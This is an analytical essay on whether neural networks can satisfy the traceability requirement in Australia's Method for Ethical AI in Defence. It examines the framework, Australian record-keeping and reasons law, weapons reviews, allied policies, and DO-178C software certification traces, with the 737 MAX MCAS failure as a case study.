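# Can neural networks meet the traceability requirement in Australia's Method for Ethical AI in Defence?

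## What does the Australian framework ask to be recorded?

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (MEAID) is a 2020 technical report by Devitt, Gan and colleagues on how Australia's armed forces and their suppliers can manage the ethical risks of artificial intelligence. The Defence Science and Technology Group, the research agency of Australia's Department of Defence, produced it with backing from the Air Force and a research centre for autonomous military systems. Devitt, Gan and colleagues want every military AI project to answer five questions. The last, under the heading of traceability, is "How are the actions of AI recorded?"

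When a person has written a program's rules, meeting the traceability requirement is mostly a matter of keeping good records. It is harder for neural networks, the systems behind most modern image recognition, because their behaviour comes from training on data. An engineer can keep all of a network's files and every number in it and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer.

MEAID grew out of a workshop in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019. According to Devitt and colleagues, 104 people from 45 organisations attended, among them military officers, civil servants, academics, arms manufacturers and the International Committee of the Red Cross. They sat at tables assigned to different military uses of AI, from weapons to personnel management, and posted ethical propositions on an online platform where others could vote and attach evidence. Only 56 of the 104 used the platform.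 They posted 84 propositions. The organisers kept those with enough evidence, enough contributors and more than 80% agreement, consulted further within Defence, and arranged the result as twenty topics under five "facets":

- responsibility: who answers for what an AI system does?
- governance: by what means do people keep control of it?
- trust: what would justify relying on it?
- law: what keeps its use within the law?
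- traceability: what record of its actions remains?

The organisers deliberately gave participants no definition of AI, so the traceability question covers both stock-control programs and neural networks. Nobody seems to have written it specifically for neural networks.

The Australian Department of Defence (2021) released the report on 16 February 2021 to support the "potential development" of policy and doctrine. According to a disclaimer on the title page, the report gives the outcomes of a workshop and does not represent an official position of Defence. So traceability is a requirement only in a loose sense, and a contractor who ignores it breaks no rule. MEAID has still had some influence. Devitt and Copeland (2021) report in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* that industry had taken it up and that Australia was trialling it in a joint project with allied defence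 laboratories. Defence now has its own policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Australian Department of Defence, 2026), which does not include MEAID in its list of related documents.

### The traceability facet

Devitt and colleagues discuss traceability in about two pages. They note that Australian law already requires Defence to record some of its decisions, and say that the growing use of AI means Defence must consider what such records look like. They write that a record might show which systems were involved, what caused what, and which people and AIs contributed to the decision.

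Workshop participants thought that the recorded information should be accessible and explanatory, that the training and expertise of the people involved should be open to scrutiny, and that Defence must keep a record of the theories and assumptions behind an AI system and of its training, testing and evaluation. Auditors should be able to obtain and understand this information.

Participants also felt that when something unlikely or harmful happens, an organisation should be able to "rewind" the decision process to find out what occurred and what it can learn. Devitt and colleagues observe that good outcomes tend to escape this scrutiny. They also caution that a decision made under uncertainty can turn out badly even when the process was defensible and the operators acted properly. Although they don't say so, the records needed for rewinding must also cover routine decisions, because nobody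 knows in advance which decision will go wrong.

Two of the twenty topics, explainability and accountability, belong to this facet. Under explainability, the participants' main example was MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 Max, which Devitt and colleagues hold responsible for hundreds of deaths. MCAS is an odd example because it was conventional software, and the failure they describe is that operators and testing authorities did not know enough about it. Better documents, given to the right people, would have helped a great deal. With a neural network, the same people may still not understand the system after reading all the documents. On that harder problem, Devitt and colleagues offer little beyond a pointer to research, a warning that some explanations make users trust a machine too much, and an admission that there is no shared definition of a sufficient explanation.

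The demands are stronger under accountability. Participants thought a system of humans and AI should be able to provide evidence of how it reached a decision, but Devitt and colleagues don't specify whether the AI, its developer or its users must supply it. They end by calling on Defence to record an AI's data, training, theoretical underpinning, decision-making models and actions, in a form that the appropriate levels of government can audit and, where appropriate, the public can see.

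### How the question reaches a contractor

MEAID comes with three tools for project teams. One is a checklist of six items, such as describing the military context and using appropriate methods of verification, and none of them mentions keeping records. Another is a risk matrix, a table in which a team enters each ethical risk, the action it will take and the person responsible. A team could enter a traceability risk there, but it is not required to.

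The question "How are the actions of AI recorded?" appears in full only in the third tool, the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP). A contractor would write this plan for Defence when a project's ethical risk exceeds "a certain threshold", which Devitt and colleagues do not specify. Clause 6.2.8.2 of their draft instructions for the plan requires the contractor to describe the methods it used to answer this and the other four facet questions. The clause does not distinguish a log of outputs from an account of reasons. It also sets no form, minimum content or retention period for the records, so a contractor could answer the question in a paragraph.

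The same draft calls for a "traceability matrix", but this is a table showing which part of the plan addresses which instruction. The contractor's records of software versions and tests would more naturally go in the configuration management plan and the verification plan, both of which rank above the LEAPP in the draft. The draft has no official standing, and its authors label it an example that is not approved for use.

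In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) made what they call the first formal application of MEAID. They applied it to an imagined command system modelled on Allied IMPACT, a research prototype that let a single operator manage 17 uncrewed vehicles in a 2018 trial. They divided the traceability question into what information to record, how accessible and explainable it is, and how to retain information about the system itself. The prototype did fairly well on these. One module recorded changes to data and which agents had made them, another captured events during trials, and an operator could look up why the system had picked one vehicle for a mission and how it had rated the others.

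That is encouraging for planning software that compares ratings, but it is weak evidence about neural networks that interpret images, because a person watched the camera feeds in the prototype. Gaetjens and colleagues also asked for a full set of definitions to accompany the method, which suggests that even a team including MEAID's lead author found its terms too vague to apply as written.

### A missed ambulance

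In an invented case, an uncrewed aircraft is filming a road near a front line. A neural network on board scores each camera frame from 0 to 1 for the presence of a red cross, the emblem that protects medical units from attack under the law of armed conflict. If the score is 0.5 or above, a warning appears on the operator's screen. An ambulance drives into view in low sun, with dust partly covering the red cross on its roof. The network scores the frame at 0.31, so no warning appears, and the operator reports the vehicle as an ordinary truck.

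The case is invented, but participants at the Canberra workshop did suggest that AI might recognise protected symbols. Devitt and colleagues cite mistaken attacks on hospitals, such as the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, as the kind of human error this might prevent. Gaetjens and colleagues expected that later command systems might rely on image classifiers to watch the feeds.

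A neural network of this kind is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. The frame enters as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (its red, green and blue), so even a small frame of 200 by 200 pixels supplies 120,000 of them. Each unit in the network multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total, usually after replacing a negative total with zero:

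$$\text{output} = \max(0,\ w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s are the weights and $b$ is one more adjustable number. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next, and the last layer turns its total into the score. An image classifier often has millions of weights.

Nobody picks the weights by hand. They start at random values, which makes the untrained network's scores worthless. The developers then run it on images that people have labelled "emblem" or "no emblem", and a formula called the loss, $L$, measures how far each score falls from its label. For every weight, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the training program moves the weight a small step that way:

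$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After many such steps, the network scores the labelled images well and, if the training went properly, new images too, although nobody has written down what a red cross looks like. Developers usually fix the weights before the system enters service, which gives a frozen model.

Training an ordinary neural network changes its weights but leaves its code, a fairly short set of instructions for doing the arithmetic, the same. Devitt and colleagues' remark that some machine learning systems can "completely overwrite their initially programmed code" is therefore misleading for these networks. An archive of the source code alone would preserve almost nothing of how the system behaves. The archive must also hold the weights, including each successive version if the system goes on learning in service.

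Suppose the archive is perfect. If a person had written the emblem detector as a set of rules, an investigator might find a line that makes the program ignore any red cross less than 12 pixels wide, measure the ambulance's emblem at 9 pixels, and know why the detector missed it. With the neural network, the investigator can print out every weight, redo every multiplication for the frame and arrive at 0.31, but still not know whether the dust, the low sun or the position on the roof brought the score down. A single weight of, say, −0.082 means nothing by itself, because its effect depends on all the weights around it and its value results from small adjustments made for thousands of different images. A neural network is opaque in the sense that people can read its code and weights without learning why it gave an output. Other methods may recover part of the reason.

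Devitt and colleagues point out that a classifier's output probability does not show whether the object belongs to any class the network learned. A score of 0.31 could mean that the network detected faint signs of an emblem, or that its training data contained nothing like a dusty roof and the score carries no information.

### Opaque and auditable at once

Two statements in MEAID's pages on traceability look hard to reconcile. Devitt and colleagues accept that some aspects of AI decisions "may remain opaque", as some human decisions do, and let the organisations that certify or acquire a system decide the level of explanation. A page later they write that, however Defence deploys an AI, its "decision-making models and actions should be recorded and auditable". It is unclear how anyone could audit a decision-making model that nobody can interpret.

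The statements are consistent if "decision-making model" means the trained network as a stored object. An auditable model is then one that an authorised person can open, run and test, and the emblem classifier would pass because its weights are on file. But participants wanted information that auditors can understand, and Devitt and colleagues add that Defence should retain "the basis of any particular AI decision" as legislation requires. A reviewing officer could not use a list of several million weights as that basis. The stored-object reading also lets a buyer require almost no explanation and still claim to have followed MEAID. MEAID does not specify which reading applies.

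In an appendix, Devitt and colleagues compare this facet with other frameworks, which differ on the same point. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), in its 2019 *Ethically Aligned Design*, wanted "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made". The Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon, asked in the same year that technical experts have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how people develop and operate it, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. An uninterpretable network fails the IEEE's standard but could well meet the Board's. When Devitt and Copeland later restated the facet, they kept the points about opacity and auditability but dropped the sentence about who determines the level of explanation, which had been MEAID's only procedure for settling how much explanation is required.

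### Five kinds of record

Much of the difficulty comes from using the word "recorded" for several different things. MEAID's demands fall fairly naturally into five kinds of record, though MEAID does not divide them this way. A neural network might meet some of these demands and fail others, so each kind needs its own test.

| Kind of record | What MEAID asks for | What it should tell an investigator about the ambulance |
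|---|---|---|
| Responsibility record: who built, approved, authorised and used the system, and which risks they accepted | The humans who took part in a decision, and their training and expertise | Who approved the classifier for this mission, and who accepted its known rate of misses |
| Development record: the requirements, data, training, versions and tests behind the system | Theories, assumptions, data, training, testing and evaluation | Whether the training and test images included dusty emblems on roofs |
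| Event log: inputs, outputs, model version, system state and human actions during operation | The systems involved, the causal chain and the AI's actions | Which frame the network received, which version scored it, and what the operator saw and did |
| Replay: running the same model again on the recorded inputs | The ability to "rewind" a decision | Whether the frame scores 0.31 again, and what it scores with the dust edited out |
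| Explanation: which factors or internal steps led to the output | Evidence of how the system reached a decision, and the basis of that decision | Why the score was low |

Whether "rewind" requires replay is a judgement. In a weak sense, an organisation could rewind a decision by reading the event log backwards from the bad outcome. But Devitt and colleagues want the exercise to yield lessons, and a log alone will seldom show what would have changed the result. Software, unlike a human witness, could conceivably run the decision again, so replay deserves its own test.

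"How a decision was made" is also ambiguous. It can mean the sequence of events, which an event log supplies: the frame arrived, version 3 of the model scored it at 0.31, and no warning appeared. It can also mean the reason for the score. A contractor could answer clause 6.2.8.2 with only the sequence, and the reader at Defence could assume that the answer included the reason.

The records also depend on one another. Replay requires the stored frame from the event log and the exact weights from the development record, so if the aircraft overwrites its video after an hour, that frame can't be replayed even if the developer kept the weights. A responsibility record showing that an officer accepted the risk of missed emblems means little unless the tests in the development record measured that risk. Of the five records, only the explanation requires someone to understand how the network works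 internally.

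## What must Australian Defence record today, by law and by policy?

MEAID is not binding, but Defence has other obligations. Its own AI policy requires officials to record certain things in writing. The Archives Act limits which records they may destroy, administrative law sometimes requires them to give reasons, and a treaty requires Australia to review new weapons. Only the policy specifically addresses AI, and it requires less recording of what AI systems do than one might expect.

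### The 2026 Policy Settings

The Policy Settings, which the Australian Department of Defence published in March 2026, cover AI from research to decommissioning, in offices as well as in combat, and expressly include frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. They apply to the department, the armed forces and the Australian Submarine Agency, but the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cyber agency, follows its own framework. Defence uses the OECD's definition of AI, which covers any machine that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations, and therefore includes the emblem classifier.

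Most of the required records concern people. Every AI capability must have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who is accountable for it at its current stage of the life cycle. Defence's examples are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, so the Accountable Officer for the emblem classifier would probably not work alongside its operator. The operator would still be accountable for their own part, and nobody can transfer accountability to the machine.

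When accountability passes from one officer to another, such as when the classifier moves from acquisition into service, Defence must document the transfer. Before the transfer, the outgoing officer must document and accept the technology's risks, limitations and controls, including how the operator is meant to keep control of the system. The outgoing officer must also tell the successor about them. If tests had shown that the classifier missed one dusty emblem in five, an investigator should be able to find the officer who accepted that risk and check whether the next officer knew of it.

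This would make a fairly good responsibility record. The policy is much weaker on recording what the machine does in service. Defence lists "Post-Incident/Impact Reviews" among its control measures but doesn't specify a log, a set of data to preserve or a deadline. A review of the missed ambulance could start with a complete record of the responsible officials but no video frame. Controls need only be proportionate to the likely and potential consequences, so a project team might argue that a system that only displays warnings needs few of them.

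### One sentence, two readings

Traceability comes up under the principle "Explainable". Defence requires that the "function and relationship between inputs and outputs" of AI technologies be traceable.

On one reading, Defence must be able to show which outputs a system gives for which inputs. A project team would write down what the classifier is for, run it on thousands of labelled frames, and record how the score changes with distance, light and dust. A neural network can meet that standard because a trained network is a mathematical function from inputs to outputs, and the team can run it repeatedly.

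On a stricter reading, there must be a log, and someone must also be able to follow a particular frame through the model and explain how it led to 0.31.

The wording favours the looser reading, because a relationship between inputs and outputs need not include the steps between them. The policy's scope also favours it. The strict reading would exclude frontier models, since nobody can yet trace every step by which they reach an answer, and it would be odd for Defence to include such models on one page and exclude them three pages later. However, "traceable" suggests a path that someone can follow, and a table of test results fits poorly under the heading "Explainable". The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026), by someone whose company works on electronic-warfare systems, adopts the strict reading and calls the standard unachievable for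 systems that learn in the field.

The looser reading seems the better one, but it isn't trivial to satisfy. Each of the 120,000 numbers in a small frame can usually take 256 values, so the number of possible frames is

$$256^{120{,}000} \approx 10^{289{,}000}$$

No team can test more than a small fraction of these. In practice, a team would document a statistical relationship, such as the share of emblems the system misses when the sun is low, and Defence doesn't specify whether that is enough. It also doesn't specify who must be able to do the tracing, or whether the duty applies to the system in general or to each output.

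A traceable output may also go unrecorded. The score of 0.31 is traceable in the sense that a replay would reproduce it, but the aircraft may not have kept the frame or the score. MEAID's question was how the actions of AI are recorded, but the 2026 policy doesn't clearly require anyone to record them.

### Keeping records

Devitt and colleagues think the Archives Act 1983 or similar legislation probably covers decisions by AI. They also report the participants' view that logistics systems should output explanations "in accordance with legislative obligations". They treat keeping records and giving reasons as one duty, but these are two duties that come from different statutes.

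Section 24 of the Archives Act forbids anyone to destroy, dispose of or alter a Commonwealth record unless an exception applies, such as permission from the National Archives or normal administrative practice. The Act has no general rule that officials must record or explain each decision. Section 24 does not cover a score that the aircraft never saves.

The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, updated in 2025, says that AI-generated content an agency creates or receives is a Commonwealth record, and that the agency must treat it like an equivalent record made by a person. The content's value determines how long the agency must keep it. Staff may delete a rough AI transcript of a routine meeting once they have filed the minutes. They must keep outputs that they rely on to make decisions, and may need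 to keep the prompts and inputs too.

The Archives expects more when an AI system makes business decisions itself, or when staff base decisions on its output with minimal oversight. The agency should then document the decision-making process "as far as possible", both for the system in general and for individual decisions. The more it relies on the system, the more it may need to keep, including inputs, decision criteria and records of design and testing. These expectations come closer to MEAID's traceability facet than anything in Defence's own policy. If a technology limits what the agency can capture, the Archives says the agency should carry out a thorough risk analysis of whether the technology is suitable. The agency may still use a neural network if it can't preserve evidence of how the network reaches decisions, but it should do this analysis first.

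The Archives clearly wrote this with offices in mind, since its examples include Microsoft Copilot, fraud detection and spam filters. But the Act applies to every kind of technology, and video that Defence holds from an uncrewed aircraft would presumably be a Commonwealth record. How long Defence must keep a frame depends on the Archives' retention rules for that class of record. The class can be hard to judge, because a frame of an apparently ordinary truck looks routine until somebody learns that the truck was an ambulance.

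### Giving reasons

Australian officials have no general common-law duty to explain their decisions, as the High Court confirmed in *Public Service Board of NSW v Osmond* (1986). Statutes create the duty in particular cases. The main provision is section 13 of the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977. A person aggrieved by an administrative decision made under legislation can usually request a written statement of the findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons, which the decision-maker must provide within 28 days. The Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 gives a similar right where the tribunal can review the decision.

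If a Defence official refuses a company a permit to export controlled technology, for example, the company can normally ask for a statement of reasons. "The model rated the application as high-risk" would be a poor answer, because it gives a piece of evidence but not the official's reason for accepting it. Under the 1977 Act, a court can order a fuller statement if the first is inadequate. The Attorney-General can keep information out of a statement by certifying that disclosing it would harm Australia's defence or security.

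The duty to give reasons under section 13 of the 1977 Act doesn't cover personnel management in the Defence Force, including recruitment, training and promotion. MEAID's workshop participants were worried about personnel management, among other areas, and discussed AI in posting, promotion and discipline. A soldier whom an AI system ranks too low for promotion can't use section 13 to find out why, and would have to go through the forces' internal complaints process.

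The reasons generally have to be a person's own. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of the Full Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. Several statutes provide that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. Where no such statute applies, what matters legally is what the official found and why. An official could give adequate reasons while using an opaque network, as long as the official had other evidence or a good basis for trusting the network on that kind of question.

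None of this is likely to apply to battlefield decisions. A commander who orders a strike is normally exercising command rather than making an administrative decision under a statute, so the victims could not demand a statement under section 13. The law of armed conflict requires commanders to take feasible precautions, but it does not generally require them to record their reasons for each attack.

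Military procedure could fill this gap. In 2026 The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published a proposal that units keep a review record after every AI-derived strike. The record would include the model's name, its confidence score, the evidence used to verify its recommendation, and any doubts about the training data. Even if adopted, the proposal would not cover a surveillance operator who reports an ambulance as a truck, unless an AI-derived strike followed.

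### Reviewing weapons

Australia is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The Australian Department of Defence's policy loosely paraphrases this as a duty to ensure that use in some or all circumstances "is lawful". Read literally, the paraphrase would allow a weapon with a single lawful use to pass, whereas the treaty requires the reviewer to look for circumstances in which using the weapon would be unlawful.

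Article 36 doesn't list the evidence a reviewer needs, but the underlying rules suggest what it is. The Protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. For a weapon that uses a neural network to find targets, the reviewer would therefore want to know how often it mistakes ambulances or civilian cars for lawful targets, whether test conditions resembled those where Defence means to use it, and what the operator can see and stop. Most of this belongs in the development record. Devitt and colleagues intended the LEAPP to feed into these reviews, so contractors have a practical reason to take its traceability question seriously. A reviewer can judge error rates without knowing why the network scored any one image as it did, but unexplained errors make it harder to predict how the weapon will behave in untested conditions.

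The amount of evidence needed may depend on the reviewer. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found limited state practice and no standard methods for such reviews. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* suggests that states may have to adapt their usual approach for AI, and anticipates a guide to good practice. Outsiders may see little of the results. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) argues for openness about how and when states conduct reviews, but accepts that they have legitimate reasons to protect the outcomes and technical detail.

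Retraining a neural network raises a further problem. If a lawyer reviews version 3 of a model and the aircraft later carries version 4, the test results in the review may no longer apply. According to The Cove, academics still debate whether an updated or retrained decision-support system needs a fresh review. It is also debatable whether the emblem classifier needs a review at all, since it only informs people who might fire a weapon. Under Defence's policy, personnel are to seek legal advice on whether and when a review is necessary.

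### What allies require

The United States adopted "traceable" as one of its five military AI principles in 2020, with wording close to the Defense Innovation Board's call for appropriate understanding and auditable methods. The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy shifted the emphasis to speed and lethality, mandated "any lawful use" of AI and ordered the removal of barriers to rapid deployment. The strategy does not seem to have repealed the 2020 principles, but it is unclear how much they still influence decisions made under deadline.

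NATO, of which Australia is not a member, combines explainability and traceability in a single principle. Under it, AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and NATO or its members should have ways to verify and validate them. The word "appropriately" is about as open to interpretation as Australia's wording.

Britain is far more specific. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive to its own staff, requires teams to record the provenance of data from collection until the AI ingests it, and to keep control of every version of the data that influences the AI's output. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. When a system changes hands, the new senior officer must understand and accept the risk of using it.

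The ministry also concedes that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain a neural network's individual decisions in terms a human would understand, and it relies on testing to establish the overall level of risk. Staff must not adopt AI where gaps in assurance would leave too much risk. This is close to the looser reading of the Australian sentence, but the ministry also states the consequences.

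### Guidance since March 2026

The Conversation called the Australian policy "thin on implementation". The policy gives few details of how the armed services will carry out its requirements or how Defence will test AI, and it is vague about monitoring and compliance. The criticism is fair as it applies to records, because the policy does not specify what a project's system should log.

The AI policy for the rest of government exempts the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026), so the team cannot rely on its rules either. The policy requires other agencies to keep a register of their in-scope AI uses, name an accountable owner for each, and assess its impact before deployment. These requirements take effect in stages between June and December 2026.

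In April 2026, the Australian Department of Defence's public page on AI governance listed only the Policy Settings as a resource. Two months later, The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) described the institutional rules as still being written and called for a way to audit high-stakes decisions made with AI. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic introduce a special issue of the Australian Army Journal as a guide to building assurance into military AI. The issue has articles on procurement and Article 36 reviews, but these are scholarship and are not binding.

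Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government plans legislation that would require frontier AI companies to accept independent evaluation of their models and notify the government rapidly of incidents. Defence might then learn more about the frontier models it buys, but the duties would fall on the companies. Unless Defence has issued unpublished internal guidance, each project team must still work out what its system should record.

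## How does safety-critical software certification keep an audit trail?

A team deciding what to record about an AI system could start with aviation, where engineers have documented safety-critical software in detail for decades. RTCA, an American standards body, publishes the main standard, DO-178C. Developers who follow it produce a certification trace, a set of documented links in both directions between each requirement and its design, code and tests.

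Australian military airworthiness rules recognise DO-178C. The Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) sets design requirements for the armed forces' aircraft, and the *Aviation Software* chapter of its design manual treats "proper application" of DO-178C as the way to achieve software assurance. Developers may use other standards, including American and British military ones, but they have to adapt them to DASA's satisfaction. DASA's public web page *Aviation software* explains that the paperwork is needed because nobody can certify software just by looking at the code, so certification depends on the process behind it.

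The amount of evidence required depends on the harm a failure could do. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes five categories of failure, from "catastrophic" to "no effect", which correspond to assurance levels A to E. Engineers choose the level based on the worst credible failure, regardless of its likelihood. As DASA explains, software doesn't wear out at random, and a fault will produce the same failure whenever the same conditions recur.

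These levels concern hazards to the aircraft. If the emblem classifier missed every ambulance, the aircraft would still fly normally, so a team might assign the classifier level E, for which DO-178C requires almost nothing. DASA's recognition of the standard therefore doesn't guarantee a certification trace for the classifier, and Defence might have to require one for other reasons.

### A landing-gear warning

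Suppose a manufacturer wants its aircraft to warn the crew if they are about to land with the wheels up. That is the system requirement. The engineers turn it into a high-level requirement for the software: sound a horn whenever the aircraft is less than 500 feet above the ground and the landing gear is not locked down. They then write low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly. One of them might be to read the height and the gear-lock signal ten times a second and switch the horn on or off accordingly. The programmer writes:

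```
horn := (height < 500) and not gear_locked;
```

The testers work from the requirements. They check that with the wheels up, the horn sounds at 499 feet and stays silent at 500, and that with the wheels locked down, it stays silent at 499.

The designers must also decide what happens if the height sensor fails, which the high-level requirement doesn't cover. They might have the horn sound if the wheels are up and the height is unknown. Engineers call this a derived requirement, because it comes from a design decision. The safety engineers need to see it, since a false alarm could distract a crew already dealing with a broken sensor.

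Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* explains why the links must run both ways. Forward links show that every requirement has code and a test, and backward links show that every line of code and every test has a requirement to justify it. Developers often keep the links in a table. In the method NASA's software handbook describes, they fill in the columns from left to right as the project advances, and a reviewer can start at a test case on the right and work back to the original requirement.

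| Link | What an auditor can ask about the horn |
|---|---|
| System requirement to high-level requirement | Why 500 feet, and does that leave enough time to lower the wheels? |
| High-level to low-level requirement | What happens at exactly 500 feet, or if the sensor fails, and who approved that? |
| Low-level requirement to code | Which line switches the horn on, and is its height in feet? |
| Code back to requirement | Which requirement justifies this line? |
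| Requirement to test | Which test would fail if the programmer had typed 50? |
| Test to result | Which version passed, and who checked the result? |

### Structural coverage

Suppose the programmer also wrote a line that silences the horn while a maintenance switch is on, and forgot to remove that line. The switch isn't in any requirement, so nobody writes a test for it, and the software passes every test.

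Structural coverage is meant to reveal lines like this. It measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests ran, so the forgotten line would appear in the results as never executed. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that the measurement shows how thorough the tests were and helps to demonstrate that the software has no unintended functions. The tutorial was written for the previous edition of the standard, DO-178B, but the same three main measures remain in use.

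Statement coverage, the weakest measure, requires every statement to run at least once. A single test at 499 feet with the wheels up is enough for the horn line. Decision coverage also requires each decision to be true in at least one test and false in at least one other, so the testers might add a second test at 800 feet with the wheels down.

If the programmer typed `or` instead of `and`, the software would still pass both tests, because the horn would sound when both conditions are true and stay silent when both are false. But the horn would also sound throughout the cruise, when the wheels are up and the aircraft is high.

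Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here:

| Below 500 feet? | Gear not locked? | Required result | Result with `or` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Horn | Horn |
| Yes | No | Silence | Horn |
| No | Yes | Silence | Horn |

The first two rows differ only in the gear, and the first and last differ only in the height. The faulty code fails two of the three tests.

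Levels A to C require statement coverage, levels A and B also require decision coverage, and only level A requires MC/DC. A decision with $n$ independent conditions generally needs at least $n+1$ tests for MC/DC, but testing every combination takes $2^n$. The difference matters in practice, since Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of level A software from five aircraft units that found two expressions with 36 or more conditions. With 36 independent conditions, the number of combinations is

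$$2^{36} \approx 6.9 \times 10^{10}$$

At 100 tests a second, running them all would take almost 22 years. MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

This method works only if the tests come from the requirements. An engineer who wrote tests by reading the faulty `or` line might expect a horn in all three rows and record three passes. Coverage also can't reveal a missing requirement. If the designers never considered a failed height sensor, there may be no code for that case and so nothing for the measurement to flag. Coverage also depends on the program's behaviour being in its written decisions, so it reveals little about a neural network, whose behaviour lies in its weights.

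### Keeping the trail current

Software changes during development, and the links have to change with it. Suppose test pilots find that a warning at 500 feet comes too late. Someone files a problem report that identifies the software version and describes what happened. The team decides to raise the limit to 800 feet, and the report eventually includes the cause and the fix.

Under configuration control, every requirement, source file, test and result has a version number, and nobody may alter an approved version without authorisation. The approved set is called a baseline. To change the limit, the team must update the requirements, code and tests, rerun the affected tests and approve a new baseline. It should also reopen the safety assessment, because the horn may now sound in situations that nobody considered before. If the programmer changes only the code, an auditor may find documents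 that are in order but don't match the software.

Independent review makes such a mismatch more likely to be noticed. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must check much of the work. The regulator, DASA, also reviews developers' software plans and audits projects at several stages. Hayhurst and colleagues advise assessors to examine how the developer explained failed tests and what rework followed, as well as the final results.

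All of this happens before the aircraft enters service. The certification trace can show that the horn should sound at 499 feet with the wheels up, but not whether it sounded on a particular flight. Investigators use flight recorders for that. A flight data recorder stores measurements such as height, speed and control positions throughout a flight, and a cockpit voice recorder stores the sound in the cockpit. Both are built to survive a crash. Their recordings might show that the horn stayed silent at 300 feet without showing whether the designers intended that.

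Devitt and colleagues ask for both a development record, which includes the certification trace, and an event log like the one a flight recorder produces.

### What the MCAS documents missed

MCAS, the flight-control software that Devitt and colleagues discuss, shows how the trail can fail even for conventional code. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX to improve handling at high angles of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If a sensor indicated too high an angle while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The FAA (2022), the American aviation regulator, later reviewed the aircraft and identified several safety issues, including that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, could reset and repeat its command, and had too much authority over the stabiliser.

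The fullest public account of the certification documents is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including Australia's. The team found that Boeing had analysed the effects of failures using Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which covered only high speeds. Boeing added low-speed values in Revision D during flight tests, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The team saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C.

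Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it didn't think that adding low speeds called for a new analysis. It also judged that several false activations would be no worse than one, because it assumed the pilots would correct the stabiliser after each. Boeing kept such assumptions in separate "coordination sheets", where nobody could easily see which requirements depended on them. The reviewers noted that "not all requirements are traceable".

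One assumption was that a pilot would respond correctly within about four seconds. MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so a false activation would move it by

$$0.27 \times 4 = 1.08 \text{ degrees}$$

before the pilot intervened, which Boeing thought manageable. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the timing, and cited research in which airline pilots took substantially longer.

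The arithmetic behind the hazard rating was also doubtful. For a "hazardous" MCAS failure, the required probability was no more than $10^{-7}$. According to the reviewers, the safety assessment multiplied the probability of a system failure, $p$, by a $10^{-3}$ chance that the aircraft would be in certain parts of its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly. That gives

$$10^{-3} \times p \leq 10^{-7}, \quad\text{so}\quad p \leq 10^{-4}$$

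The system could then fail a thousand times as often and still meet the target. The reviewers said this was not a standard industry approach. Public accounts of the rating differ. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that, according to Indonesia's investigation, Boeing hadn't considered MCAS malfunctions hazardous or catastrophic. The two accounts may refer to different flight conditions.

Independent review didn't correct these problems. The FAA initially kept approval of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to a Boeing unit that did certification work on its behalf. An FAA office of 45 people oversaw that unit, which had about 1,500. The description of MCAS was scattered over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for an older 737. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. MCAS was also dropped from the draft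 crew manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training didn't fully know about it. This largely supports Devitt and colleagues' complaint that operators and testing authorities knew too little, although the reviewers thought the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS.

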